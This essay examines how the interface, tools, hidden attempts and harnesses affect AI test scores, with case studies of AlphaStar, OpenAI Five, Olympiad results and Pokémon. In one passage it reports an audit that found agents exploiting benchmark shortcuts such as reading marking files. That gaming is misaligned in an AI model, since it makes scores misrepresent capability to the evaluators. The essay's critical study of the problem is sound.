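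The other difficulty is that an adapter can give useful help with very little computation. Aaronson asks whether 432,150 is composite, that is, whether it has factors other than 1 and itself. People generally find this question hard for large numbers, but here it is easy for anyone who notices the final 0. An adapter could show the actor where to look just by printing that digit in bold. Limits on computation therefore rule out adapters that do heavy work, but testers also have to look for hints.

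### Measuring what a trivial actor scores

Aaronson's conjecture suggests a practical check, which is to take away the waterfall and see whether the chess gets worse. A tester can replace the real actor with a trivial one that cannot do the task, keep everything else the same, and run the test again. If *A*₀ is the trivial actor, the result is

*S*(*D*(*A*₀(*E*(*t*)))).

If this score is high, something other than the actor is earning the marks.

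The tester has to choose a trivial actor that could exploit the kind of help they suspect. If the factoring adapter shows the answer on the screen, a random guesser would still nearly always fail, but a program that copies whatever it sees would score 100%. The same program would score 0% if the adapter showed 8,633 instead of the pair. A program that does nothing can expose a fault in the scoring. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes a test that counted an agent as successful when it returned nothing, although such an agent cannot look up information or interpret ticket rules. The check covers everything from task to score, so when a trivial actor scores well, the tester still has to find out which part is at fault.

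Hernández-Orallo and Dowe built a version of this check into their exercises by making the expected score of a random player exactly 0. The averages of 0.237 and 0.259 in the later experiment were therefore well above what random moves would score. But the expected score of 0 applies only to random players. In one of their examples, a robot can press one of three buttons. A robot that always presses the first averages +½, and one that always presses the second or the third averages −¼. The three strategies average 0, but the first still earns half the maximum while ignoring everything around it. Testers need many different environments for such luck to cancel out.

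A low score for a trivial actor does not prove that the interface is thin, because some help is useful only to an actor that already has some ability. The bold digit does nothing for a program that copies its input. Similarly, answers left within reach help only an actor that is capable enough to find them. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that a score supports a claim about a capability only if success requires that capability. They audited 2,385 records of AI agents working on 15 benchmarks, looking for shortcuts such as recovering public solutions or reading files used in the marking. On the Frontier Science benchmark, 67.0% of the records contained evidence of such openings and of agents exploiting them. A do-nothing program would have missed these openings, but a tester can read the records to see how an agent got its answer.

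Another way to detect partial help is to use a weak actor instead of a trivial one. For the question about 432,150, the weak actor could be a child who knows that numbers ending in 0 are multiples of ten but often forgets to check the last digit. If the child's score rises sharply when that digit is bold, the formatting is helping with the task.

### The best interface or the same interface

Interfaces that do none of the solving may still differ greatly in how well they suit a particular actor. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo mention Kate Allatt, who had locked-in syndrome. People around her believed she was in a vegetative state until they realised that she could spell out words by blinking. She would have scored zero on a test that required speech.

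They therefore define an actor's universal score as the best score it can get under any permitted configuration of the interface. With *A* for the actor, the formula is

*U*(*A*, *M*, Θ) = max over θ in Θ of [lim as τ → ∞ of Υ(*A*, *M*, θ, τ)].

*M* is the family of tasks, θ is one configuration, Θ is the set of permitted configurations, τ is the testing time and Υ is the ordinary test score. In words, the tester runs the actor through the tasks for long enough under every permitted configuration and keeps the highest result. The configurations in the formula vary in timing and resolution, such as how long a picture stays on the screen and how detailed it is. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo apply the same reasoning to the choice between text and pictures.

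The rule against interfaces that solve the task matters more here because the formula selects whichever interface produces the highest score. If Θ includes the adapter that shows prime factors, the formula will select that adapter. Testers therefore have to remove every interface that leaks the answer before they search Θ for the best one.

Testers also can't establish the true maximum in practice, because there may always be a better interface that nobody has tried. The best score found so far therefore tends to underestimate the actor's ability. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo note that researchers who study animals can take decades to find the right set-up. They also warn that a long search may lead to an overestimate, because the practice may train the actor. A tester can reset some programs to their original state before each attempt, but can't do this with a person or an ape.

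Short tests add another source of error. An actor that answers ten yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin has a 56/1,024 chance, or about 5%, of getting at least eight right. If the tester tries 20 interfaces with fresh questions each time and keeps the best score, that score will be eight or more about two-thirds of the time. The formula avoids this by assuming unlimited testing time. A real tester can avoid it by using one set of questions to choose the interface and a new set to measure the score.

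Many testers would rather give every test-taker the same interface. To compare the two approaches, suppose a person and a program must find routes through mazes, and the tester can present each maze as either a list of which rooms connect or a drawn map. The figures are invented.

| Display | Person | Program |
|---|---|---|
| List of connections | 30% | 90% |
| Drawn map | 85% | 20% |

The program scores 60 points higher than the person when both use the list, and the person scores 65 points higher when both use the map. When each uses the interface that suits it best, the scores are 85% and 90%. This last comparison is the most informative about how well each can find a route, because the two low scores probably reflect trouble reading the display. Researchers who compare species already use a different interface for each. Guimaraes, Zheng and Perona (2025) gave people a virtual maze game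 adapted from an earlier study of mice, and found similar performance and striking parallels in how the two species learned. The comparison would have been useless if the mice had also been given the video game, even though the interfaces would then have been identical.

The identical interface is better when reading the display is part of the job. A delivery company whose maps exist only as drawings needs to know that the program will find the route 20% of the time. The program's 90% score on lists helps only if the company is prepared to convert its maps, and then it should test the converter and the program together.

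The best-interface comparison can also be unreliable in research, because the result can depend partly on how much effort went into each interface. Testers usually know what suits people, so they may put a lot of work into the map and give the program the first text format that runs. Publishing all four scores, along with the number of displays the testers tried for each actor, would let readers judge whether uneven effort affected the comparison.

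A map can be unfair even when the person and the program both use the same one. If the layout software draws the shortest route as a straight line, it has already solved the maze. The person can see that line at a glance, but a program that reads images badly gains nothing from it. The tester can check for this by running a trivial actor that always goes straight ahead and seeing whether it reaches the exit.

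## StarCraft II and Dota 2: limits on speed, sight and data access

In a real-time video game, unlike an untimed maze on paper, the time it takes to read the display and press the keys can decide who wins. Between 2017 and 2019, DeepMind and OpenAI built programs that beat professionals at two such games, StarCraft II and Dota 2. Players argued about whether the programs had won through strategy or through a better interface. Although the matches are now several years old and each program could play only one game, the matches show in detail what happens when testers try to give a machine human limits.

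### Screen and mouse, or a list of numbers

StarCraft II is usually played by two people, who each gather resources, build a base and an army, and try to destroy the other's buildings. In Dota 2, two teams of five fight over a map, and each player controls one character, called a hero. In both games, a fog hides what happens far from a player's own side.

A person plays through a screen, headphones, a mouse and a keyboard. The screen shows one part of the map in detail, and the player must move this view, called the camera, to look elsewhere. Checking a unit's condition can take a click. In controlled experiments, even the simplest reaction to something on a screen takes a person about 250 milliseconds. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) use this figure for comparison in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* and add that reactions during a real game are probably slower.

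DeepMind's StarCraft program, AlphaStar, received a list of units with their positions and damage, and gave its commands as coordinates and unit identifiers, so it could not misclick. The fog of war still applied, so a person could in principle have found out everything on the list, but only by spending time and attention on it. An interface can therefore give one player a large advantage in a real-time game even if it adds no information.

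### AlphaStar's ten wins

In December 2018, AlphaStar beat two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, five games to none each. TLO played Protoss, one of the game's three races, although he specialised in another. MaNa was among the world's ten strongest Protoss players. DeepMind kept the results secret until a broadcast in January 2019.

DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) argued that the program had won through better decisions, not faster clicking or direct access to game data. AlphaStar averaged 277 actions per minute, against 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and took 350 milliseconds on average to react. Five days later, DeepMind clarified that TLO's figure was high because he used rapid-fire keys, and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

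The other complaint was that AlphaStar received details of every visible unit on the map at once, as if it were playing with the camera zoomed right out. DeepMind replied that the program switched its attention between places about 30 times a minute, much as the professionals did. But AlphaStar kept receiving details of a battle after switching its attention elsewhere, which a person can't do.

*The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (AI Impacts, 2019) is the most careful study of the speed complaint. In the second game against MaNa, AlphaStar's fastest five seconds came in the middle of a battle, at a rate of 495 actions per minute, with each action directed at a particular unit. MaNa's fastest five seconds ran at a higher rate, 615, but came early in the game, when he was flicking back and forth between his workers and his main building, which probably made little difference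 to the result.

The study also found that in professional games between people, players often reached 550 to 600 actions per minute outside combat, sometimes just by holding down a key. In combat they usually peaked at 200 to 350, and the author could not confidently find anyone above 400 to 450 after excluding stray clicks and base-building. AlphaStar averaged more than 400 over five seconds of combat on 14 occasions. The author concluded that AlphaStar had probably won through speed, but that the question was harder to settle than many critics assumed.

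### Why an average does not limit a burst

An invented minute of play shows why the averages were misleading. Suppose the minute includes one battle that lasts five seconds.

| | Person | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Actions in 55 quiet seconds | 280 | 150 |
| Actions in the five-second battle | 20 | 50 |
| Total for the minute | 300 | 200 |

The program acts a third more slowly than the person over the whole minute, but two and a half times as fast during the battle. A cap of 300 actions per minute would not affect it. If the person also misses with one click in five, the program makes 50 useful actions in the battle and the person makes 16.

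DeepMind had also capped actions over shorter periods, using figures from human play. The shortest window was five seconds, capped at 600 actions per minute, which still allowed 50 actions in the battle. A professional can reach that rate by repeating a key, but AlphaStar could use the whole allowance on precise commands. According to Boing Boing, one critic, Pietikäinen, suspected that the cap had to be high because AlphaStar had learned useless clicks from human games and could not unlearn them.

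This speed changed which strategies worked. A large group of Stalkers, a mobile Protoss unit, should normally lose to a large group of Immortals, which are slower and tougher. A commenter on the AI Impacts article pointed out that the Stalkers can win if each is controlled well enough, for example by pulling back every damaged one just in time. The designers balanced the game around human physical limits, so the relative strengths of units change for a player without those limits.

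### The camera and the later limits

DeepMind also built a version of AlphaStar that had to move a camera and could act only within the camera's view. MaNa beat it live during the January broadcast. On the StarCraft site TL.net, a reader of *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019) objected to the headline and suggested reporting 10–0 for the direct interface and 0–1 for the camera interface.

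One game can't show that the camera caused the loss. The new version had trained for only seven days, about half as long as the agents that had beaten MaNa. Training time mattered a lot. In DeepMind's tests, the agents that beat MaNa won 94% of their games against the less-trained ones that had beaten TLO. MaNa also found a gap in AlphaStar's tactics. When he kept threatening its base with a flying transport, AlphaStar chased the transport with units that can't shoot at flying targets instead of building one that can.

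In a better-controlled comparison, DeepMind trained one new agent with the camera and one without it against the same set of opponents. The two ended up almost equally strong. But the opponents were other versions of AlphaStar, so the test could not show how much the wider view helped against people.

In October 2019, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues published a fuller account in *Nature*, titled *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. They wrote that people disagree about what makes a real-time match between a person and a computer fair, so they worked out the conditions with professional players and Blizzard, the game's publisher. A professional approved these conditions. TLO is a co-author of the paper, so the process was not fully independent.

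The new limits covered sight, speed and delay.

- AlphaStar had to choose where to point a camera. Some details of enemy units outside the view were hidden, and certain actions, such as placing a building, worked only inside it.
- It could make at most 22 non-duplicate actions in any five seconds. At that rate it could make 264 in a minute, and in the invented battle above it would have 22 actions against the person's 20.
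- About 110 milliseconds passed between an observation and the resulting action. AlphaStar also had to decide in advance when to look next, on average 370 milliseconds later, so it could react late to a surprise.

Unlike a human player, AlphaStar still received a list of units instead of an image, and it could select its own units anywhere on the map. It could also target things outside the camera view more accurately than a person could, though it was less accurate inside the view. The action limit covered each five-second window as a whole, and one game step lasts 45 milliseconds, so AlphaStar could in principle take all 22 allowed actions within about one second. Vinyals said in Rock Paper Shotgun's *We spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft* that AlphaStar never received information that a human camera view could not provide, but he began to concede that it probably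 saw some things more precisely.

Under these limits, AlphaStar played anonymously on Blizzard's European server against people who had opted in to the experiment. It reached ratings of 6,275 with Protoss, 6,048 with Terran and 5,835 with Zerg. That put it above 99.8% of about 90,000 ranked players and in Grandmaster, the top league, with all three races. The final version played 30 games with each race. Anonymity kept opponents from studying it, so the ratings don't measure how well it would have done against repeat opponents looking for weaknesses.

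Vinyals and colleagues also measured how the limits affected performance. An early version that had only learned to imitate people won 87% of its games against the strongest standard computer opponent they used with the camera limit, and 96% without it. Tighter caps on actions made AlphaStar weaker, as expected, but so did looser ones. The researchers suggest that with more actions available, the program spent its training perfecting its control of individual units and learned fewer strategies.

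### OpenAI Five

The number of actions matters a great deal in StarCraft, where players control large armies, but reaction time matters more in Dota, where a player mostly controls one hero. OpenAI's first Dota program, which beat a leading professional in a restricted one-on-one game in 2017, reacted in 67 milliseconds. In June 2018 the team version, OpenAI Five, reacted in 80 milliseconds, which OpenAI (2018) acknowledged was faster than a human. Before a public match that August, OpenAI raised the reaction time to 200 milliseconds and reported no evidence that this changed how the program played.

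In the final version of OpenAI Five, the reaction delay came from the way the program ran. Dota 2 produces 30 frames per second, and the program received an observation every fourth frame. The game kept running while the program computed its response, so an action took effect five to eight frames after an unexpected event, or 167 to 267 milliseconds, with an average of 217. This saved computing power and brought the program's reactions closer to human speed.

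Reacting equally fast is harder in Dota than in a laboratory test, because a player has to notice one event among many instead of waiting for a single signal. The AI researcher Mike Cook pointed to moments when OpenAI Five, even with its 200-millisecond delay, interrupted a spell or combined several heroes' abilities in ways that seemed impossible for people.

At each observation, the program received about 16,000 values, including health, positions and items. Berner and colleagues say they took care to include only information available to a human player, but the program got all of it at once, while a person has to click around to find it. They say they did not use the screen image because they wanted to study planning rather than vision, and because drawing every frame of every training game would have multiplied the computation needed many times over.

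The feed also gave the distance from the program's hero to every listed unit and estimated when an approaching projectile would land. OpenAI's code worked out from other data whether an enemy unit was attacking the hero. A person has to judge these things by eye, and misjudging a distance can waste a spell. Providing them goes beyond reformatting, by the strict standard for a thin interface. But the feed also left out some things that people could see. An early version omitted the zones where one hero's shrapnel was falling, and the program learned to walk out of them only because its health was dropping.

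OpenAI also wrote fixed rules for several decisions that players normally make: which items to buy, which abilities to improve first, which items to keep ready, and how to use the courier that delivers purchases. It had started with a simple scripted player and gradually handed control to the learning system. Each transfer took engineering work and could destabilise training, and OpenAI stopped when the program was already beating the best people. Berner and colleagues think the program would eventually have done better without the scripts. The wins should still be credited to both the trained network and the scripts, because choosing items well is part of playing Dota well.

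The rules of the game also differed. The final matches used 17 of the 117 heroes. They also banned items that let a player control several units at once, because supporting those items would have complicated the system. Earlier matches had given every hero a courier that could not be killed, a restriction that OpenAI's *The International 2018 Results* called very impactful. OpenAI removed it for The International 2018, where the program lost both its games.

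In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. It then played 7,257 public games and won 99.4% of them, although in 3,140 of those wins the human side abandoned the game. One team beat it ten times in a row. Because both sides had to use the small pool of heroes, the results are strong evidence of skill at that version of Dota but weaker evidence of skill at the full game.

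### What would make a match fair

Canaan, Salge and colleagues (2019), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, reviewed these disputes along with older ones about chess and Go. They start from the idea that a contest is unfair if circumstances that should not affect the game substantially favour one side. They list seven ways in which a person and a program can differ:

- input, such as a screen or a table of data;
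- output, including speed, precision and the choice of actions;
- experience, meaning time spent on the game;
- knowledge that others have compiled, such as a book of chess openings;
- computing power;
- psychology, since people get tired and nervous;
- common sense, such as expecting a coin to be good and a fire to be bad.

Limits on camera view and reaction time restrict only input and output, so they do not remove the machines' large advantage in experience. A single AlphaStar agent played up to 200 years of StarCraft during training, and OpenAI Five played 180 years of Dota every day. In contests between people, we usually treat extra practice or knowledge as part of a player's skill, but many people consider the same advantages unfair in a machine. People tend to have the advantage in common sense, and replacing the data feed with a screen image would increase it.

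Canaan and colleagues conclude that a completely fair match would need a machine essentially equivalent to a human, including a human body and history. They still think the matches have some value. In Go, a person placed the stones for DeepMind's program AlphaGo, and few people would say that a robot arm would have made it a better player. Similarly, if researchers had required programs to play from screen images, they could not have studied strategy in video games until they had solved computer vision.

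People who favour restrictions want to separate strategy from speed. The AI Impacts author argues that we already know computers are fast, so the interesting question is whether they make better decisions. Restricting players to a camera view and capping their actions makes it harder to win by speed alone.

A former semi-professional StarCraft player replied in the comments that this misunderstands the game. People can press keys much faster than they do in a real match, as MaNa's early bursts showed, but working out what to do slows them down. On this view, quick and exact control is mostly quick thinking, so a cap penalises the machine for being good at the game, as slowing down a chess program would in speed chess. People who use such methods outside games may also want a system that can handle more information and act faster than a person, which is a practical reason not to limit its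 speed.

The semi-professional is probably right that no cap can cleanly separate thinking speed from hand speed. But that difficulty doesn't explain AlphaStar's perfect aim, which comes from sending a unit's identifier instead of moving a mouse. Testers can also learn something without matching human limits exactly. Another commenter suggested setting the machine's limits slightly below human level, so that a win would almost have to come from better decisions. A loss would be hard to interpret, because the limits might have caused it.

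When a program with no interface limits loses, the loss is good evidence of poor strategy, because the interface gave it every advantage. Before AlphaStar, the best StarCraft programs could make tens of thousands of actions per minute or view the whole map, and they still lost to strong amateurs. A tester who has the resources to run a program both with and without limits learns more by doing so than by arguing over which single setting is fair. The best-interface view supports including the unrestricted version, provided that the data feed doesn't make decisions for the program.

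### Playing from the screen

Programs had learned to play simple Atari games from screen images by 2013. In a 2016 survey by AI Impacts, the median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2021 a program using only video of the screen would beat the best StarCraft II players at least half the time. About two years after AlphaStar's matches, a commenter on the AI Impacts article noted that no such program had appeared. Another said that, as far as they knew, nobody had worked on the problem since AlphaStar's 2019 online trial, so the missed forecast is weak evidence of the problem's difficulty.

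Later work on screen images moved towards models that can play many games. Google DeepMind's SIMA, introduced in 2024, receives the screen image and a written instruction and outputs keyboard and mouse commands. It carried out short tasks in several 3D games but did not compete against professionals. General-purpose language models have also played from screenshots, most famously in Pokémon, where battles wait for the player's next command, so a slow reply does little harm. Using the screen removes the advantage of a direct data feed, but a program that reads pixels can still measure distances and place clicks more exactly than a person.

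## The Mathematical Olympiad: translation, tools and many attempts

OpenAI gave its Dota program a data feed because it wanted to study planning rather than vision. Google DeepMind made a similar choice in mathematics in 2024. Its programs could not work from problems written in English, so people translated the problems by hand.

The test was the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest for school students. Contestants get three problems in each of two four-and-a-half-hour sessions and may use only pen and paper. Each problem is worth seven points, so a perfect score is 42.

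### The translated problems of 2024

DeepMind's main program, AlphaProof, works in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), AlphaProof solved three of the translated problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. A second program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem 19 seconds after receiving its translation. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers marked the proofs by the contest's rules and awarded 28 points, one point short of a gold medal.

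The translators acted as the encoder, so they might have done some of the solving. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) explain in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* that DeepMind first consulted the judges, who cared mainly about whether the system could solve the formal problems, not whether it could translate them. Contestants may also receive the problems in their own language.

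The experts seem to have revealed little about the solutions. Where a problem asked for an answer as well as a proof, they left the answer blank in the Lean version. AlphaProof still needed two to three days for each problem it solved. In a side experiment, DeepMind's automatic translator also succeeded on exactly those three problems. But it translated only 60% of 50 representative Olympiad problems correctly at the first try, and someone has to notice when a translation is wrong. For a day, even the experts could not translate one of the 2024 problems. AlphaProof never solved that problem, so their work on it did not add to its score.

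Unlike a translation into Spanish, a translation into Lean does allow automatic checking, and the system relied on this heavily. For each problem that required an answer, Gemini 1.5 Pro, a general language model that could run Python code, guessed 500. AlphaProof then spent up to ten minutes trying to refute each guess. It eliminated 99% of the wrong guesses on one problem, 98% on another and 7% on the hardest. At the full ten minutes each, 500 guesses would take a single machine 83 hours.

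To find the proofs, the system generated hundreds of thousands of variants of each problem, and AlphaProof trained on them. A student would have to read the problem, go away to practise on similar ones for two or three days, and then come back to answer it. Hubert and colleagues also measured how much the extra computing helped on 258 past Olympiad problems:

| Average computing per problem, on Google's AI chips | Problems solved |
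|---|---|
| 2 minutes on one chip | 33.2% |
| 12 chip-hours | 43.7% |
| 50 chip-days, with training on variants | 53.9% |
| 500 chip-days, with training on variants | 58.3% |

Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, who won an Olympiad gold medal, called the 2024 result great work but noted that it took a lot of computing for each problem and human help with the translation. Two provers, a language model that guessed answers, the Lean checker and the translators together earned the 28 points.

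### Gold in 2025 and full marks in 2026

A year later, Google DeepMind no longer needed the translators. Luong and Lockhart (2025) report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that a language model read the official problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the contest's time limit. It solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, the gold threshold. IMO coordinators graded the proofs by the same criteria they used for students.

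OpenAI reported the same score on the same five problems. Its announcement, which *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* reproduces, describes two sessions of four and a half hours with no tools or internet. Three former medallists marked each proof and had to agree on the score. OpenAI did not arrange grading with the IMO.

The IMO confirmed that Google's solutions were complete and correct, but did not examine the system that produced them. Its president, Gregor Dolinar, said in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* that the organisation could not validate the methods, including the amount of computing used. The scores are therefore better established than the conditions under which the models produced the proofs.

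The two equal scores are also weak evidence of which model was better. An Olympiad usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the 2025 Olympiad had only one hard problem, which was exceptionally hard. A model that could barely solve the first five problems and a much stronger one that narrowly missed the sixth would both have scored 35.

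Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that in July 2026 a model from the Chinese company Xiaohongshu, or RedNote, became the first AI to get full marks. Huawei also announced a perfect score. Only seven of the 666 human contestants got one. According to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026), the companies received the problems after the students had finished and had to submit by a deadline. Xiaohongshu said that the rules strictly prohibited human intervention and that the organisers graded the solutions. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave the same problems to four other systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and all four scored the full 42.

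These conditions exclude a helpful translator, but they leave open how many attempts each model made and whether it could run code.

### What a contestant may not have

Most of the things that the Olympiad forbids have a counterpart in AI systems.

| Forbidden to contestants | AI counterpart | DeepMind, 2024 | Google DeepMind, 2025 | OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator or computer | Code execution, proof checker | Python and Lean | None | None |
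| Internet or textbook | Search, stored documents | Library of proved theorems | No internet, but a collection of solved problems | None |
| Extra days | Longer computing | Two to three days for most problems | None | None |
| Teammates | Parallel attempts | 500 guesses, many searches | Parallel thinking | Not stated |
| Advice during the exam | Hints in the prompt | Worked examples for guessing answers | General hints | Not stated |

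How much each feature helps depends on the problem. Code can test small cases, which is useful when a problem asks for all the numbers with some property, but these tests only suggest an answer and don't prove it. A search engine would be a serious flaw in the 2026 arrangement, because people could post solutions online between the students' exam and the model's.

Luong and Lockhart write that Google gave the model access to a collection of high-quality solutions, which could mean that it studied them beforehand or that it could consult them during the exam. Contestants all study old solutions but may not bring them into the room. The general hints are also hard to classify as preparation or as help during the exam. A coach can spend years giving a student such advice, and a model that reads it at the top of its prompt gets it at a different time, though perhaps not in a different amount.

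### Tao's objection and the replies

After the 2025 results, Tao argued that what AI can do varies by several orders of magnitude with the resources and help it gets, and with how people report the results. Mowshowitz (2025) reproduces the argument in full and replies to it in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*.

Tao asked readers to imagine different rules for a national team of six students. The team leader might give them several days for each problem, rewrite the questions in a more convenient form, or let them use textbooks and the internet. The six might work on one problem together and tell each other about dead ends. The leader might point them towards promising approaches, submit only the best of their six solutions, or quietly withdraw the team if none was good. The students would still have produced every solution, but Tao thought some of these changes could let a team that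 might not always reach bronze under the normal rules reliably win gold.

A time limit does not cap the amount of work done on a problem either. Tao also imagined a machine that gives the students months or years while only four and a half hours pass in the exam room. A company can get a similar effect by using more chips.

He concluded that people should be wary of simple comparisons between AI models, or between models and contestants, unless the teams accept a test method they did not choose. He declined to comment on any result whose method the company had not disclosed before the contest, and added that his remarks were not about any one company.

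Mowshowitz accepts these objections but thinks they matter mainly for ranking models of similar ability. He argues that most high-school students would still score zero even with extra days, teammates and the chance to pick their best solution. He considers parallel attempts fair because AI systems can also make them in real work, and compares them to a person's neurons firing at the same time.

One online reader complained that Tao had moved from appreciating AI to denying that anyone could compare it with people. Another replied that Tao accepts such comparisons if researchers state their method in advance, say exactly what they are comparing and justify their interpretation. The second reading fits Tao's text much better.

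Tao and Mowshowitz are mostly answering different questions. The 2025 proofs are strong evidence that AI systems could solve Olympiad problems, which hardly anyone could do even with generous help, but weak evidence that either model was as good as a student who scored 35 working alone with a pen. By 2026, several systems had scored full marks, so it was clear that AI systems could solve the problems, but whether they were as good as such a student still depended on the conditions.

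### What ten attempts are worth

The arithmetic supports Tao's claim about bronze and gold. Suppose a solver gets a problem right 20% of the time and makes ten independent attempts. The chance that all ten fail is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so a perfect selector, which always recognises a correct attempt, would raise the success rate to about 89%. Picking one of the ten at random would leave it at 20%.

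Suppose the solver faces six such problems and must solve five for gold. Its chance of gold is 0.16% with one attempt at each problem, and 87% with ten attempts at each and a perfect selector.

Real gains are usually smaller. If the selector picks a correct attempt only half the time when one exists, the success rate on a single problem falls to about 45%. The attempts may also fail for the same reason. A solver that always solves a fifth of the problems and never solves the rest also averages 20%, but making ten attempts doesn't raise its score.

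Selection cannot help a solver that has no chance of success, which is why Mowshowitz's typical student still gets zero. But a solver that succeeds on average once in a thousand attempts would have a 63% chance of solving the problem if it had 1,000 independent attempts and a perfect selector.

Credit for a solution therefore depends partly on who or what selects it from the attempts. Lean selects formal proofs almost perfectly, because it accepts a proof only if every step is valid. Proofs in ordinary language have no such checker, so a person or a model has to judge them, and judging a long proof takes mathematical skill. If the model judges its own attempts, it deserves credit for that skill. OpenAI's Alexander Wei said that the company's 2025 model "knew" it had no correct solution to the sixth problem, and the model submitted none. If staff had picked out the good proofs, they would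 have deserved some of the credit.

The same calculation applies to Tao's example of a team that quietly withdraws. If ten companies each have an independent 20% chance of gold and only the winners announce their results, there is an 89% chance that the public will hear of at least one gold, but it won't hear of the failures.

### One visible answer, many hidden attempts

AlphaProof is publicly known to have tried 500 guesses, but users of a commercial product may not be able to tell how many tries led to the one answer they see. The provider may have run many attempts, compared them and discarded most. Deep Think, the Gemini mode that Google used at the 2025 Olympiad, explores several possible solutions at the same time and combines them before it answers.

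Scientific American compares this kind of selection to several students who work separately, then meet and submit only the best solution. Human scores would probably rise too if contestants could do this. A single contestant also tries several approaches and crosses out the ones that fail, but these aren't counted as separate attempts because one person makes them all, using their own time. Parallel attempts by one model fall somewhere between these cases. The same trained network produces all of them, but each attempt takes no time away from the others, and running a hundred more requires only more money.

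The hidden attempts matter little to a buyer, because the price and the delay already reflect them, but they can mislead a researcher who is comparing two models. If one provider runs a single attempt per question and the other runs 50, the researcher will record one answer from each and may report both as first-try scores. In the terms of the earlier pass@k example, the second score could be close to a pass@50 with the provider's selector in place of the marker. Only the provider can say how many attempts it ran and how it chose among them, because the answer doesn't show either.

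Outside teams can also add such machinery themselves. Four teams competed in a 2026 round of First Proof, a test of research-level mathematics. Nature reports that a UCLA team with a harness built on ChatGPT came second, ahead of OpenAI's own team, which used ChatGPT without a harness. A Princeton harness that mainly used Gemini 3.1 Pro came behind both. So a harness may have helped ChatGPT, but having one didn't guarantee beating a product without one. Although OpenAI's team added nothing around ChatGPT, the product may still have run similar machinery internally.

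### Scores with and without tools

For some tests, tool use is reported more openly, with separate scores for models with and without tools. Humanity's Last Exam, created by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, has 2,500 expert-level questions in mathematics, the natural sciences and the humanities. According to an online digest of Anthropic's results, also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*, Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them.

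The difference is 7.9 percentage points, or about 200 questions. The first score comes from something like a closed-book exam, in which the model can use only what it learned in training and what it can work out, while the second comes from something like an open-book exam with a computer.

In this case, "with tools" meant web search, fetching web pages, running code and calling tools from within programs. It also included compaction, a form of memory that summarises a long session so that the model can keep working. The two scores can't show how many of the 200 questions compaction accounts for, or whether search mattered more than code.

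Search also creates a risk that part of the tool score measures how well a model finds answers online, where people discuss the exam's questions. To reduce this risk, Anthropic blocked known sources of such discussion and had another model, Claude Opus 4.6, read the records of every attempt. If Claude Opus 4.6 confirmed that an answer came from such a source, Anthropic marked it wrong.

Comparing a score with tools to one without can make progress look much larger than it is. A later model that scored 70% with tools would be 5.3 points above Mythos Preview's score with tools, but 13.2 points above its score without them. The official ranking for Humanity's Last Exam left tools out, so people who looked up the best score could get the wrong answer. This is partly why Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* exists. Testers could also give human experts the same tools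 as the models, as was done in TasteVal, a test of AI research skill.

Even a score labelled "no tools" can include another model's work. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards could pass a sensitive question to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, found that this happened on about 8% of the tasks in its combined index, mostly scientific questions. Fable 5 ranked first on the index with the substitute's answers included. But *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5's standing dropped significantly in tests that counted refusals as failures or measured the two models separately. On Humanity's Last Exam, Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions. Counting the substitute's answers could therefore add up to nine points to its score, slightly more than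 Mythos Preview gained from all its tools.

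## Pokémon: how much of the playing the software did

Playing through Pokémon takes tens of thousands of decisions in a row, whereas a question in Humanity's Last Exam needs only one answer. In early 2025, language models made almost no progress in the game without a lot of extra software. Several models have since finished it, and people still disagree about how much of that success was due to the software.

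Pokémon Red and Blue are nearly identical 1996 games for the Game Boy, a handheld console. The player walks a character from town to town, catches creatures, trains them to fight, and must win eight badges before the final battles. Speed matters little, but a language model has to read a small, blocky picture, remember which caves it has searched, and keep to a plan for days. In NYU Tandon's *AI models compete in classic Pokémon game challenge*, the games researcher Julian Togelius puts reading the picture ("What do these pixels mean?") first among these difficulties.

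David Hershey of Anthropic started the challenge by streaming Claude's attempts at Pokémon Red online. An earlier Claude model had failed to leave the starting location, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through a small part of the game in 35,000 actions. Joel Zhang, a software engineer unaffiliated with Google, then set Gemini to play Pokémon Blue. A third project used OpenAI's models.

### Three models, three harnesses

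Each project ran the game in an emulator, a program that imitates the console. The harness sends the model a screenshot and presses the buttons the model chooses. It can also read the emulator's memory, where the game stores exact facts such as the player's position and which squares are walls. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) lists what each harness supplied in mid-2025, and Zhang describes his own harness in *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025).

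| | Claude | Gemini | GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | Walkable and blocked squares coloured in | Grid drawn on top | Yes |
| Text from game memory | Location, walkable squares, creatures | Position, creatures, map details | Location, creatures, money, square colours |
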